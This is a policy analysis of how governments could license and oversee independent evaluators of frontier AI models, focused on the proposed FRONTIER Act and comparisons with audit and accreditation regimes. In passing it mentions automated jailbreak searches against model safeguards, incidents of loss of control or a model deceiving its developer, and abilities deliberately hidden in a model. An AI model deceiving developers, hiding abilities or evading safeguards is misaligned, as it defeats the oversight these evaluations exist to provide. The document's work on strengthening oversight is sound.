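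For example, the government could require high confidence that even the most effective known methods of attack would not get a model to help someone make a biological weapon. A group of experts would decide whether each applicant's testing gave that confidence, and would keep re-examining the firms it licensed. One firm might employ biologists to question the model, while another might train a second model to search for prompts that defeat the first model's safeguards. Investors would have a reason to fund better testing, because developers would have to buy it.

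Hadfield and Clark want these firms to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since a firm keeps its licence only if it achieves the outcome the government sets. They accept that this works only if the government can tell when a firm is falling short, and cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where government oversight was missing or badly underfunded.

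*Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adjust to how hard the regulators were looking. It recommends rewarding regulators unless they miss a danger they should have caught. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences has a similar logic.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary version, in which companies seek certification and use it as a seal of approval. A state could encourage them by protecting them from some lawsuits. States would recognise one another's certificates, much as they do driving licences, and the federal government could take over later. Fathom also supports the FRONTIER Act, although the bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers.

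### What needs a licence

The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires two kinds of outside check, and only the more demanding one needs a licence:

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer followed its own frontier AI framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Who needs it | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
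| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Licence | None | From the Commerce Department |

The largest developers need both. The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But no official checks any of this beforehand, so the developer could still look for a lenient auditor. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks would at least make it harder for a developer to pass by promising very little.

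King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out a loophole in the thresholds. A company that spent far more than $10 billion on research but had no product to sell would not need an IVO, because the requirement applies only to companies with both high spending and high revenue. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

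### Getting a licence

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then grant and revoke licences. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft gave this job to the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing institute. King thinks CAISI can be useful without being a regulator, by developing test methods that both officials and companies respect.

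An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would get developers to fix problems, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

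The bill defines a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $300 billion, and an IVO thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Another IVO runs the same tests but puts the chance at 5 per cent. The expected loss is then $500 billion, so the model fails. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but any way of weighing benefits against risks will depend on such estimates. Nobody has a reliable method for choosing between 1 and 5 per cent. The IVO also has to estimate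 the benefits, which safety testers are not especially good at.

No applicant could honestly promise that its plan will *ensure* an acceptable result. The Under Secretary would have to either reject everyone or read that word loosely, which would leave wide discretion over whom to admit. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on each licence. The Under Secretary could also make admission more objective with a practical test, such as asking applicants to find an ability deliberately hidden in a model.

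### Reports and reassessments

Once hired, an IVO would have the right to see the developer's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems, including for models the developer uses only internally. Its reports would have to describe any material limits on this access. METR and Apollo Research have had to negotiate for much less access than this.

The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer that dislikes the findings can't hide them from the government by hiring another IVO. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within a week.

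The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, to replicate earlier findings, check promised fixes or respond to an incident. The Under Secretary could use this power to have a second IVO repeat randomly chosen assessments, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. This would probably be the best way to find careless IVOs, but the bill does not require it.

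The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, and on what keeps others out of the market. Congress would learn early from these reports if there were too few IVOs, but the GAO would not check individual assessments.

The developer does not have to follow the IVO's recommendations. It faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking duties such as giving access, but none for leaving a weakness unfixed. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Fathom wants the government to be able to make developers fix problems earlier. Fathom is right, because there is little point in paying experts for early warnings if the government can act only once a catastrophe is imminent.

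### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified have failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
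- it has broken its duties under the bill's section on verification

Compulsory revocation should make it harder to tolerate a failing IVO for years, as American regulators did with the audit firm BF Borgers. But read literally, the rule on broken duties would make an IVO lose its licence for submitting one report a day late, and the Under Secretary might avoid making any finding at all rather than impose so harsh a penalty. A ban on new clients, or a deadline to improve, would be easier to use. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action, which might allow for such measures. It has no transition period for the clients of an IVO that loses its licence.

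When models have fallen short, the IVO can keep its licence by proving that it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make those fixes was to blame. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing, even if this annoys the client. It might also tempt IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. The signed opinion limits this tactic because the IVO must eventually state whether the developer's response is good enough.

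### Judging IVOs by catastrophes that rarely happen

Fathom praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when an IVO's work fails in practice, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal much about an IVO. Suppose a careless IVO has two clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that neither causes one in five years is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 per cent. If a careful IVO also has two clients but keeps each one's yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the five-year figure is about 99 per cent. Both IVOs will probably have clean records, so the government will not know which deserves its licence.

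The bill's wording helps a little. The Under Secretary could act when a model's safeguards prove inadequate, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including stolen models, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Such incidents are more common than catastrophes. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as one, and an IVO that had recently approved OpenAI's controls would have had to explain its decision. But a single incident seldom proves that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, so repeated assessments are likely to expose more bad IVOs than outcomes will.

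### The developer still chooses

The developer would choose its own IVO. King argues that reputation will maintain standards, because no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough IVO may well be slow and expensive, and developers have little reason to reward thoroughness. King argues more convincingly that a lax IVO could lose its licence. Gujarat's pollution regulator could also disqualify dishonest auditors, yet false reports were common until plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors.

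The bill bans fees that depend on the result, but only for compliance audits. It leaves IVOs' pay to the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest.

Anthropic (2026) had suggested stronger remedies in June, in a policy framework for governments. The framework would require large developers to engage a qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report and any redactions. Governments would explore licensing evaluators and either fund them directly or arrange pooled funding. To prevent "evaluator shopping", an agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

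An official can judge an evaluator's reasoning as soon as the report comes out, without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic presents ratings and random assignment only as possibilities, and it still chooses its own evaluators. But Congress could add random assignment to the FRONTIER Act fairly easily, because the bill would already create a list of licensed IVOs to draw from.

The small number of clients is harder to fix. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin describes the bill as focusing on a "handful of companies". If six developers divided their business evenly among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients and get half its assessment income from each. Hadfield and Clark imagined five or ten regulators overseeing perhaps 1,000 companies, and warned that competition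 would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies needed regulating.

### Immunity for IVOs

The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and the bill takes its definition of misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A company that lost billions of dollars in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied about the model that caused it. The bill does not give developers this protection. The June draft also had a liability shield for IVOs, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

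Some protection from liability is justified, because the threat of ruin might make evaluators turn down the most dangerous models, and insurers might refuse to cover such work. But the bill's protection goes too far, especially as its other penalties for IVOs are weak. It forbids an IVO to lie knowingly in a report but sets no fine, so the main threat is the loss of its licence. Hadfield and Clark mention the rating agencies' protection from liability as part of what went wrong before 2008. A better compromise would be a cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to that amount. This would make carelessness expensive for an IVO without necessarily ruining one that made an honest mistake.

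### One official with the power to license

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require a Senate vote or provide a fixed term. The Under Secretary could favour friendly IVOs, or refuse a licence to one that had embarrassed a company the administration liked. The president's party has repeatedly changed the direction of the American audit regulator, even though it has a five-member board.

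An Under Secretary who disliked the system could also stop it from starting by licensing no IVOs. Developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to an IVO with room for a client, so if none is licensed, no developer ever has to hire one. The rule is a sensible way to avoid queues like Europe's for medical device assessments, but the bill also needs a date by which the government must either license an IVO or do the assessments itself.

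Supporters can point to several checks on the Under Secretary. The licensing rules must go through public comment, and GAO would tell Congress if no IVOs existed. State attorneys general can opt in to receive IVOs' reports and sue developers that break their duties, even if the federal government does nothing. But neither GAO nor the attorneys general can grant a licence, and an applicant that challenged a refusal in court might wait years for a decision.

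### Independent of the whole industry

The bill requires an IVO to be independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the developer it assesses. This is hard to reconcile with being paid by AI developers. A strict interpretation could exclude Irregular, which sells to developers, and perhaps METR, which uses developers' models for free. It could also exclude many of the best experts, who have worked for developers or own shares in them.

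*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests ways to use these people's knowledge without giving them control. Rules could require staff to sell their shares and bar people who had recently worked in the industry from the IVO's board, and the law could limit the proportion of staff who had recently worked in the industry. With a limit of one third, an IVO of 30 people could employ ten engineers who used to work for developers. These rules would be much better than excluding everyone with a connection to the industry.

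An IVO may also subcontract parts of an assessment, though it remains responsible for all of it. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence and bring in a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. This would make more expertise available, but the nonprofit would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules.

### Blocking state audit laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has caused more argument than the licensing system. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according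 to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, but it has no end date. States could not impose new rules for AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and protect children from it. The changes persuaded some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

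The bill's effect on existing state laws is unclear. King describes the clause as covering new state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists existing ones, including SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly audits. If the summary is right, Illinois could not enforce that requirement, and California could not carry out AB 1's proposal to place state-assigned evaluators inside developers. California's existing laws on IVOs and registered auditors might remain in force, since they don't require developers to hire anyone.

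The sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules, and several audits on the same question would be wasteful. But the bill would block state audits before federal ones had begun. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the limits on states would apply at once, while federal compliance audits might not start until July 2028. Developers would probably not have to hire an IVO until 2029, a year after the first licence, whereas Illinois audits are due from 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by letting states enforce their own audit laws until the federal system was working.

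Anthropic takes a stricter view of preemption. It argues that Congress should override state laws only if the federal system is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and then only for the functions that system takes over, such as licensing evaluators. It also argues that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The FRONTIER Act is arguably not strong enough to justify preemption on these terms, because it does little about evaluator shopping and lets the government block a dangerous model only once the risk is imminent.

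Congress is unlikely to settle these questions quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats did well in November's elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would still have to survive a possible veto, and the administration prefers light regulation.

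## The regimes compared, and who could keep the list for AI

The older systems, the Gujarat experiment and the arrangements for AI give very different answers to the same questions:

| Regime | Who admits | On what evidence | Who picks and pays | How failures come to light | Who can remove | Cost of removal to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser root programs | Each browser maker | Audits, public documents, public comment | Websites pick and pay the certificate authority, which picks and pays its auditor | Public logs, self-reports, outside researchers | Each browser maker | Websites must switch, usually with months of notice |
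| Laboratory accreditation | Accreditation body | Watching tests, shared samples | The laboratory's customer | Visits, shared samples, complaints | Accreditation body | Usually small, and sometimes limited to certain tests |
| US audit-firm oversight | Audit regulator (PCAOB) | Written application | The audited company | Inspectors read working papers | PCAOB or SEC | A rush for new auditors, and possibly fewer large firms |
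| Gujarat experiment | Pollution regulator | Qualifications | Researchers picked at random and paid from a pool | Surprise repeat measurements | Pollution regulator | Small, with dozens of other firms |
| EU notified bodies | National authority | Usually an accreditation certificate | Usually the manufacturer | Supervision, accidents | National authority or Commission | Certificates can last nine months if another body takes over |
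| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Its own judgement | Developer | Commission's tests, outside researchers | Nobody | None |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Its own judgement | Developer | Published results, whistleblowers | Nobody | None |
| California IVOs | State agency | Application and documents | The assessed company | Mostly the IVO's own yearly report | State agency | Small, since nobody has to hire an IVO |
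| FRONTIER Act IVOs (proposed) | Commerce official | Plan, staff, independence | Developer | Incident reports, extra assessments | The same official | Possibly severe, with no transition period |

Illinois and the EU's Code are unusual in letting developers choose an assessor that no official has approved. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit schemes in fields from finance to toys and found that every scheme in which the audited party chose and paid a third-party auditor also required some form of accreditation. They warn that if a company also sets the scope of its audit and nobody has to act on the results, the audit may be no better than the company checking itself.

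Strict entry requirements did not keep accredited cannabis laboratories or Gujarat's certified auditors honest. The older systems caught many of their worst failures when someone repeated the work or read the raw evidence. The American AI laws and bills rely more on written reports.

### One missed danger under four systems

Suppose an evaluator reports in January that a new model cannot break into a power station's control systems. In April, university researchers give the model better tools and it succeeds. The evaluator has three other clients, all frontier developers.

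If a gatekeeper worked like a browser maker, the evaluator would have to publish an account of its mistake within days and answer questions from anyone. It would probably stay on the list if it explained the error and quickly retested its other clients' models. If it stalled, the gatekeeper would announce a date after which it would accept no new reports from the evaluator. The other clients could use their existing reports until those expired, giving them time to find a replacement. But if the evaluator had used the same faulty method on all four models, the gatekeeper would have to reject the old reports immediately.

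A laboratory accreditor would ask whether the evaluator had followed its accredited procedure. If the procedure did not call for better tools, the evaluator might have done everything correctly, and the accreditor would have to review the method it had approved. If the evaluator had skipped steps, the accreditor could suspend its accreditation for cyber tests alone. ISO/IEC 17025 would give the evaluator's other clients some protection, because it requires a laboratory that discovers faulty work to consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, tell customers and recall the work.

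An audit regulator's inspectors would read the evaluator's working papers to check whether it had enough evidence in January to support its report. This is the best way to tell carelessness from bad luck, but it is slow. The inspectors might not come for a year or more, the evaluator could contest their findings, and the published inspection report would not name the client. The other three developers might keep using a careless evaluator without knowing it. If the regulator eventually shut the evaluator down, they would all need a new one at once.

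Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer might not have to report the researchers' discovery, because the U.S. House text does not list a dangerous ability that researchers demonstrate safely among its "critical safety incidents". The IVO would have to report once it decided that its favourable finding was no longer valid, but it could lose its licence as a result, so it has a reason to delay that decision.

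The bill is much stronger once officials know about the danger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. By default, the order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

The IVO would then lose its licence if the Under Secretary found that the model's safeguards had been inadequate. The IVO could not argue that it had warned the developer, because it had missed the danger too. Read literally, the bill has no exception for a danger that nobody could have found in January. Raji and colleagues describe a more flexible rule for food auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration may, but need not, withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier it certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

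The IVO's three other clients would each be breaking the law until they hired another licensed IVO. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day, so a two-month search could in theory cost each of them $60 million. The government probably wouldn't demand that much, but an official who foresaw the problem might avoid making the finding that would end the licence.

The browser approach is fastest and best for the other clients, but the audit inspection is most likely to establish who was at fault. A gatekeeper for AI could use both by stopping the evaluator from taking new clients while inspectors read its files.

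### When honesty pays

An evaluator that cared only about money would report honestly if

q × V > B

Here q is the chance that someone discovers a false pass and the gatekeeper removes the evaluator for it. V is the future income the evaluator would lose, and B is what it gains by pleasing the client.

Suppose that V is $10 million and B is $1 million. Honesty pays if q is above 10 per cent. But q depends on the gatekeeper's willingness to act as well as on the chance of discovery:

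| Gatekeeper's policy | Chance of discovery | Chance of penalty once discovered | q | Income at stake | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes readily | 30% | 80% | 24% | $10 million | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Reluctant to remove | 30% | 20% | 6% | $10 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Usually bans new clients instead | 30% | 90% | 27% | $4 million | $1.08 million | Yes, just |

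The last row shows that a milder penalty can deter an evaluator better than removal if the gatekeeper is more willing to use it.

The same reasoning applies to effort, with B as the money an evaluator saves by cutting its tests short. Here the gatekeeper must also avoid punishing evaluators for bad luck. Suppose a careless evaluator has a 24 per cent chance of being removed, but a careful one has a 15 per cent chance of being removed for dangers it could not have found. Carelessness then adds only nine percentage points to the risk of removal, an expected loss of $0.9 million, which is less than the $1 million the evaluator saves on tests. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory revocation could have this effect.

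The gain from pleasing a client also depends on how many clients the evaluator has. There is good evidence that clients punish bad news. Raji and colleagues cite research on American car emissions tests, which found that owners were significantly less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car. If an evaluator has n clients who pay equal fees, and an honest bad report would certainly lose it one of them, then B is V divided by n. The condition becomes

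q > 1/n

With ten clients, an evaluator has a financial reason to be honest if q is above 10 per cent. With two, q must be above 50 per cent, and it is hard to imagine a gatekeeper discovering and punishing more than half of all false passes. The condition no longer depends on V, so higher fees alone would not help. Having somebody else assign the evaluator would help much more, because B would then fall close to zero and even a small chance of removal would be enough.

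Evaluators care about things besides money, and METR takes no fees from developers. The calculation is more useful for predicting how a commercial market would behave once the law requires developers to buy assessments.

### What removing the largest evaluator does

Suppose four evaluators have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares, which here gives 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly would score 10,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

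If the gatekeeper removes the largest evaluator and its clients spread among the others in proportion to their size, the remaining shares are 50, 33.3 and 16.7 per cent, and the total rises to about 3,890. The new leader has half the market, so it will be even harder for the gatekeeper to remove. Removing the smallest evaluator instead would raise the total to only about 3,580.

The effect on capacity is even more uneven. Losing the largest evaluator would leave the other three with two thirds more work, while losing the smallest would leave them with only a ninth more. Evaluators could probably absorb a ninth by working harder for a few months, but two thirds would require hiring, and there may not be enough qualified people to hire.

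A large evaluator can therefore expect more leniency than a small one. The gatekeeper could reduce this advantage by capping each evaluator's share of compulsory assessments, or by paying smaller evaluators to keep some staff in reserve. Both measures cost money, and a cap might prevent developers from using the best evaluator. But they have to be in place before the gatekeeper needs to remove an evaluator.

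Better oversight can increase market concentration. DeFond and Lennox (2011), which Raji and colleagues cite, found that inspections of American audit firms improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. That was good for investors, who had many other small firms to turn to. If inspections drove out two of four AI evaluators, average quality would rise, but the remaining two would be almost impossible to remove.

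### Does anyone in AI hold the browser's position?

A browser maker can reject a certificate authority by changing its own software, because a secure website does not work properly without a certificate that the browser accepts. An AI model works just as well without an evaluation, so rejecting an AI evaluator has no effect unless someone refuses to buy, host or permit models that lack an acceptable evaluation.

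Cloud providers come closest among private companies. They control much of the computing power developers need, and could refuse to run a model until an evaluator on their list had assessed it. Unlike a browser maker, they could also apply this requirement to models that a developer uses only internally.

But the largest cloud providers have serious conflicts of interest. Google develops frontier models itself, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Frontier developers are also among their most valuable customers. A developer could avoid the list by using its own data centres, if it has them, or by moving to a less demanding provider.

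Apple and Google could set a similar condition for phone apps. That would affect many consumers, but developers could still sell to businesses, offer their models through websites and use them internally.

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a model, when it used export controls against Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. This would make the power more predictable, but it would still be a power over models in an emergency. A list of evaluators would have the force of a browser's root store only if the law barred developers from releasing or using certain models without a current report from an evaluator on the list. Nobody in AI can enforce a list that way today, and only governments can create that power for the whole market.

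### The candidates

A gatekeeper needs to resist capture, understand the work, have the authority to make decisions that others accept, and be able to enforce them. No candidate is strong in all four respects:

| Candidate | Resistance to capture | Competence | Legitimacy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | High | Low | High, but only over evaluators they hire |
| State agency | Medium | Low at first | High at home, lower abroad | High with a suitable law |
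| Cloud providers | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Insurers and large buyers | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium | Medium for everyday risks |
| Accreditation body | Medium | High for settled tests | Medium | Low unless others require accreditation |
| Profession | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Mixed board | Medium to high | Medium | Potentially high | Depends on the law |

**Developers** know which evaluators find real problems because they see the work from the inside, so whoever keeps the list should ask for their evidence. But developers benefit from lenient evaluators, and a list that several developers kept jointly would have the same weakness.

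**A state agency** is the obvious choice where mistakes could kill large numbers of people. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. Public bodies did more of the auditing in concentrated industries and where audits were "critical", meaning that outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help write the tests, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, they mostly leave the tests to private firms and check those firms.

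Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should do the most sensitive model evaluations themselves, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and most security practices, and run standard tests that need no special access. This division is sensible, but the researchers studied how governments have organised audits without measuring whether the audits worked. Some of their measurements are also crude. For example, they rate accounting as unconcentrated using a census category that includes tax preparers and bookkeepers, although four firms audit most of the American stock market by value.

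The study estimates that overseeing auditors takes far fewer people than replacing them. Scaled to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, its estimates are 600 to 900 audit staff for an agency as involved as the aviation regulator and fewer than 30 for one that works like the overseers of accounting. The industry is now much larger than that, and Stein and colleagues call the figures rough, but the difference is large enough to matter.

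A government could also start by doing evaluations itself and hand some of them to private auditors later. An agency that never does an evaluation may struggle to recognise a bad one. In several of the nine regimes, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies used their access to learn how to write clearer standards, which private auditors could then apply.

A legislature risks creating a licensing power without the capacity to exercise it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes its licensing official in a single line of the definitions. That official would have to write the licensing rules and the rules for developers' frameworks at the same time.

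**Large buyers and insurers** could act without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits by auditors with certain accreditations before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. A shared list would also suit hospitals and banks, few of which could judge an evaluator alone. But buyers care most about failures that would hurt them, and a model can serve a hospital well while helping a criminal elsewhere. Buyers also have no influence over a developer with little interest in business customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, the example Brundage and colleagues give.

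Insurers have a similar limit. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits accidents in the everyday use of AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from general policies. If exclusions are allowed, companies will know they need separate cover, and insurers will have a reason to ask who audited the model. If existing policies remain ambiguous, insurers may not learn what they have covered until after a disaster.

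**An accreditation body** already has methods for judging competence, which the other candidates would have to invent. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation through a professional organisation to government licences. They argue that demand for AI audits will grow quickly, that licensing reduces the supply of services, and that governments lack the staff to do all the audits themselves. They add that accreditation can exist alongside public oversight.

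Their evidence supports easier admission more than it supports private gatekeepers. Several of the studies they cite found that changing the entry requirements for American accountants had no meaningful effect on quality. A private accreditor that demanded long qualifications could reduce supply as much as a government that did so. The better lesson is to spend less effort checking applicants' credentials and more inspecting their work.

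**A profession** of AI evaluators could help its members agree on what counts as good work. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. AI evaluators could also learn from reviewing each other's work. But the profession should not rely on peer review for discipline, because members of a small profession will often be judging friends, rivals or future employers.

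### An oversight board

**A mixed board** could draw on several of these groups without belonging to any of them. Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would monitor auditors, set the scope and standards of their work, and decide whether they must rotate. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. It might also vet auditors before they can access a company's systems. Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or pay them from a central fund.

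The proposal predates today's frontier evaluators and focused mainly on harms such as discrimination in hiring and housing. It would admit a wide range of auditors, including journalists and campaign groups, because they have often found problems that companies and officials missed. For frontier models, such a board would need to distinguish people who may test a public product from the much smaller number who can safely see a model's weights or its most dangerous abilities.

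Some evidence suggests that this kind of oversight works. Lamoreaux (2016), another study in the survey, found that auditors whom the American audit regulator could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, most of whom were abroad. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. Raji and colleagues also admit that their evidence is selective, and that one safeguard may work only when others are in place.

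The hardest question is who appoints the board. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments should be able to appoint and remove members, that many members should come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that funding should come from varied sources. They also want the board to be able to pay more than a government department. Because several governments would control appointments, a US president who disliked the board could not replace all of its members, which new administrations have done at the American audit regulator.

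International membership would not guarantee every country real influence. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by government institutes, and in all three the lead institutes also ran the models. A board could reproduce this division if a few rich countries supplied all its computing power and technical staff. It could avoid this by giving smaller members access to the models and a share of the budget for commissioning tests.

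### Splitting the powers

Several bodies could divide these decisions. An accreditation body could admit evaluators for specific kinds of test, a public agency could assign them to developers, and an oversight board could inspect their work and remove those that failed.

The main advantage is that each body has less reason to protect a bad evaluator. A body that approved an evaluator may be embarrassed to admit the mistake. An agency that has to find an evaluator for every developer will want to keep as many as possible. A separate board has neither problem, so it should be more willing to act, which raises q in the deterrence calculation.

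The EU will have part of this arrangement when the AI Office assigns work to notified bodies that national authorities have approved.

Splitting the powers would be harmful if removal required everyone's consent. If three bodies decide independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to remove a bad evaluator, the chance that all three agree is about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The board should therefore be able to remove an evaluator on its own authority, after hearing the evaluator's defence. It could consult the assigning agency about when the removal takes effect, so that other evaluators have time to take over the work, but the agency should not have a veto.

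Each body might also assume that another is dealing with a problem. The assigning agency might hear that an evaluator had missed deadlines, while the accreditor knew that the evaluator's best engineers had left. Together these facts might justify an inspection, even though neither would alone, so the three bodies would need a shared record of complaints, staff changes and inspection results. The bodies would also compete for the same few experts, so a small country might do better with two, one to admit and assign evaluators and the other to inspect and remove them.

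The agency that assigns evaluators would need rules to keep it from developing favourites. Long assignments let evaluators learn a developer's systems, but familiarity can make them lenient. Short and colleagues (2016), also in Raji and colleagues' survey, found in almost 17,000 supplier audits that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. The agency could keep the same organisation in place for several years while changing some of its people.

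The agency could also respond quickly to a suspected failure by giving the evaluator no new assignments while the board investigates. But it could use the same power to withhold work from an evaluator that had embarrassed the government. It should therefore have to give written reasons for any pause, and the pause should end automatically after a few months unless the board extends it.
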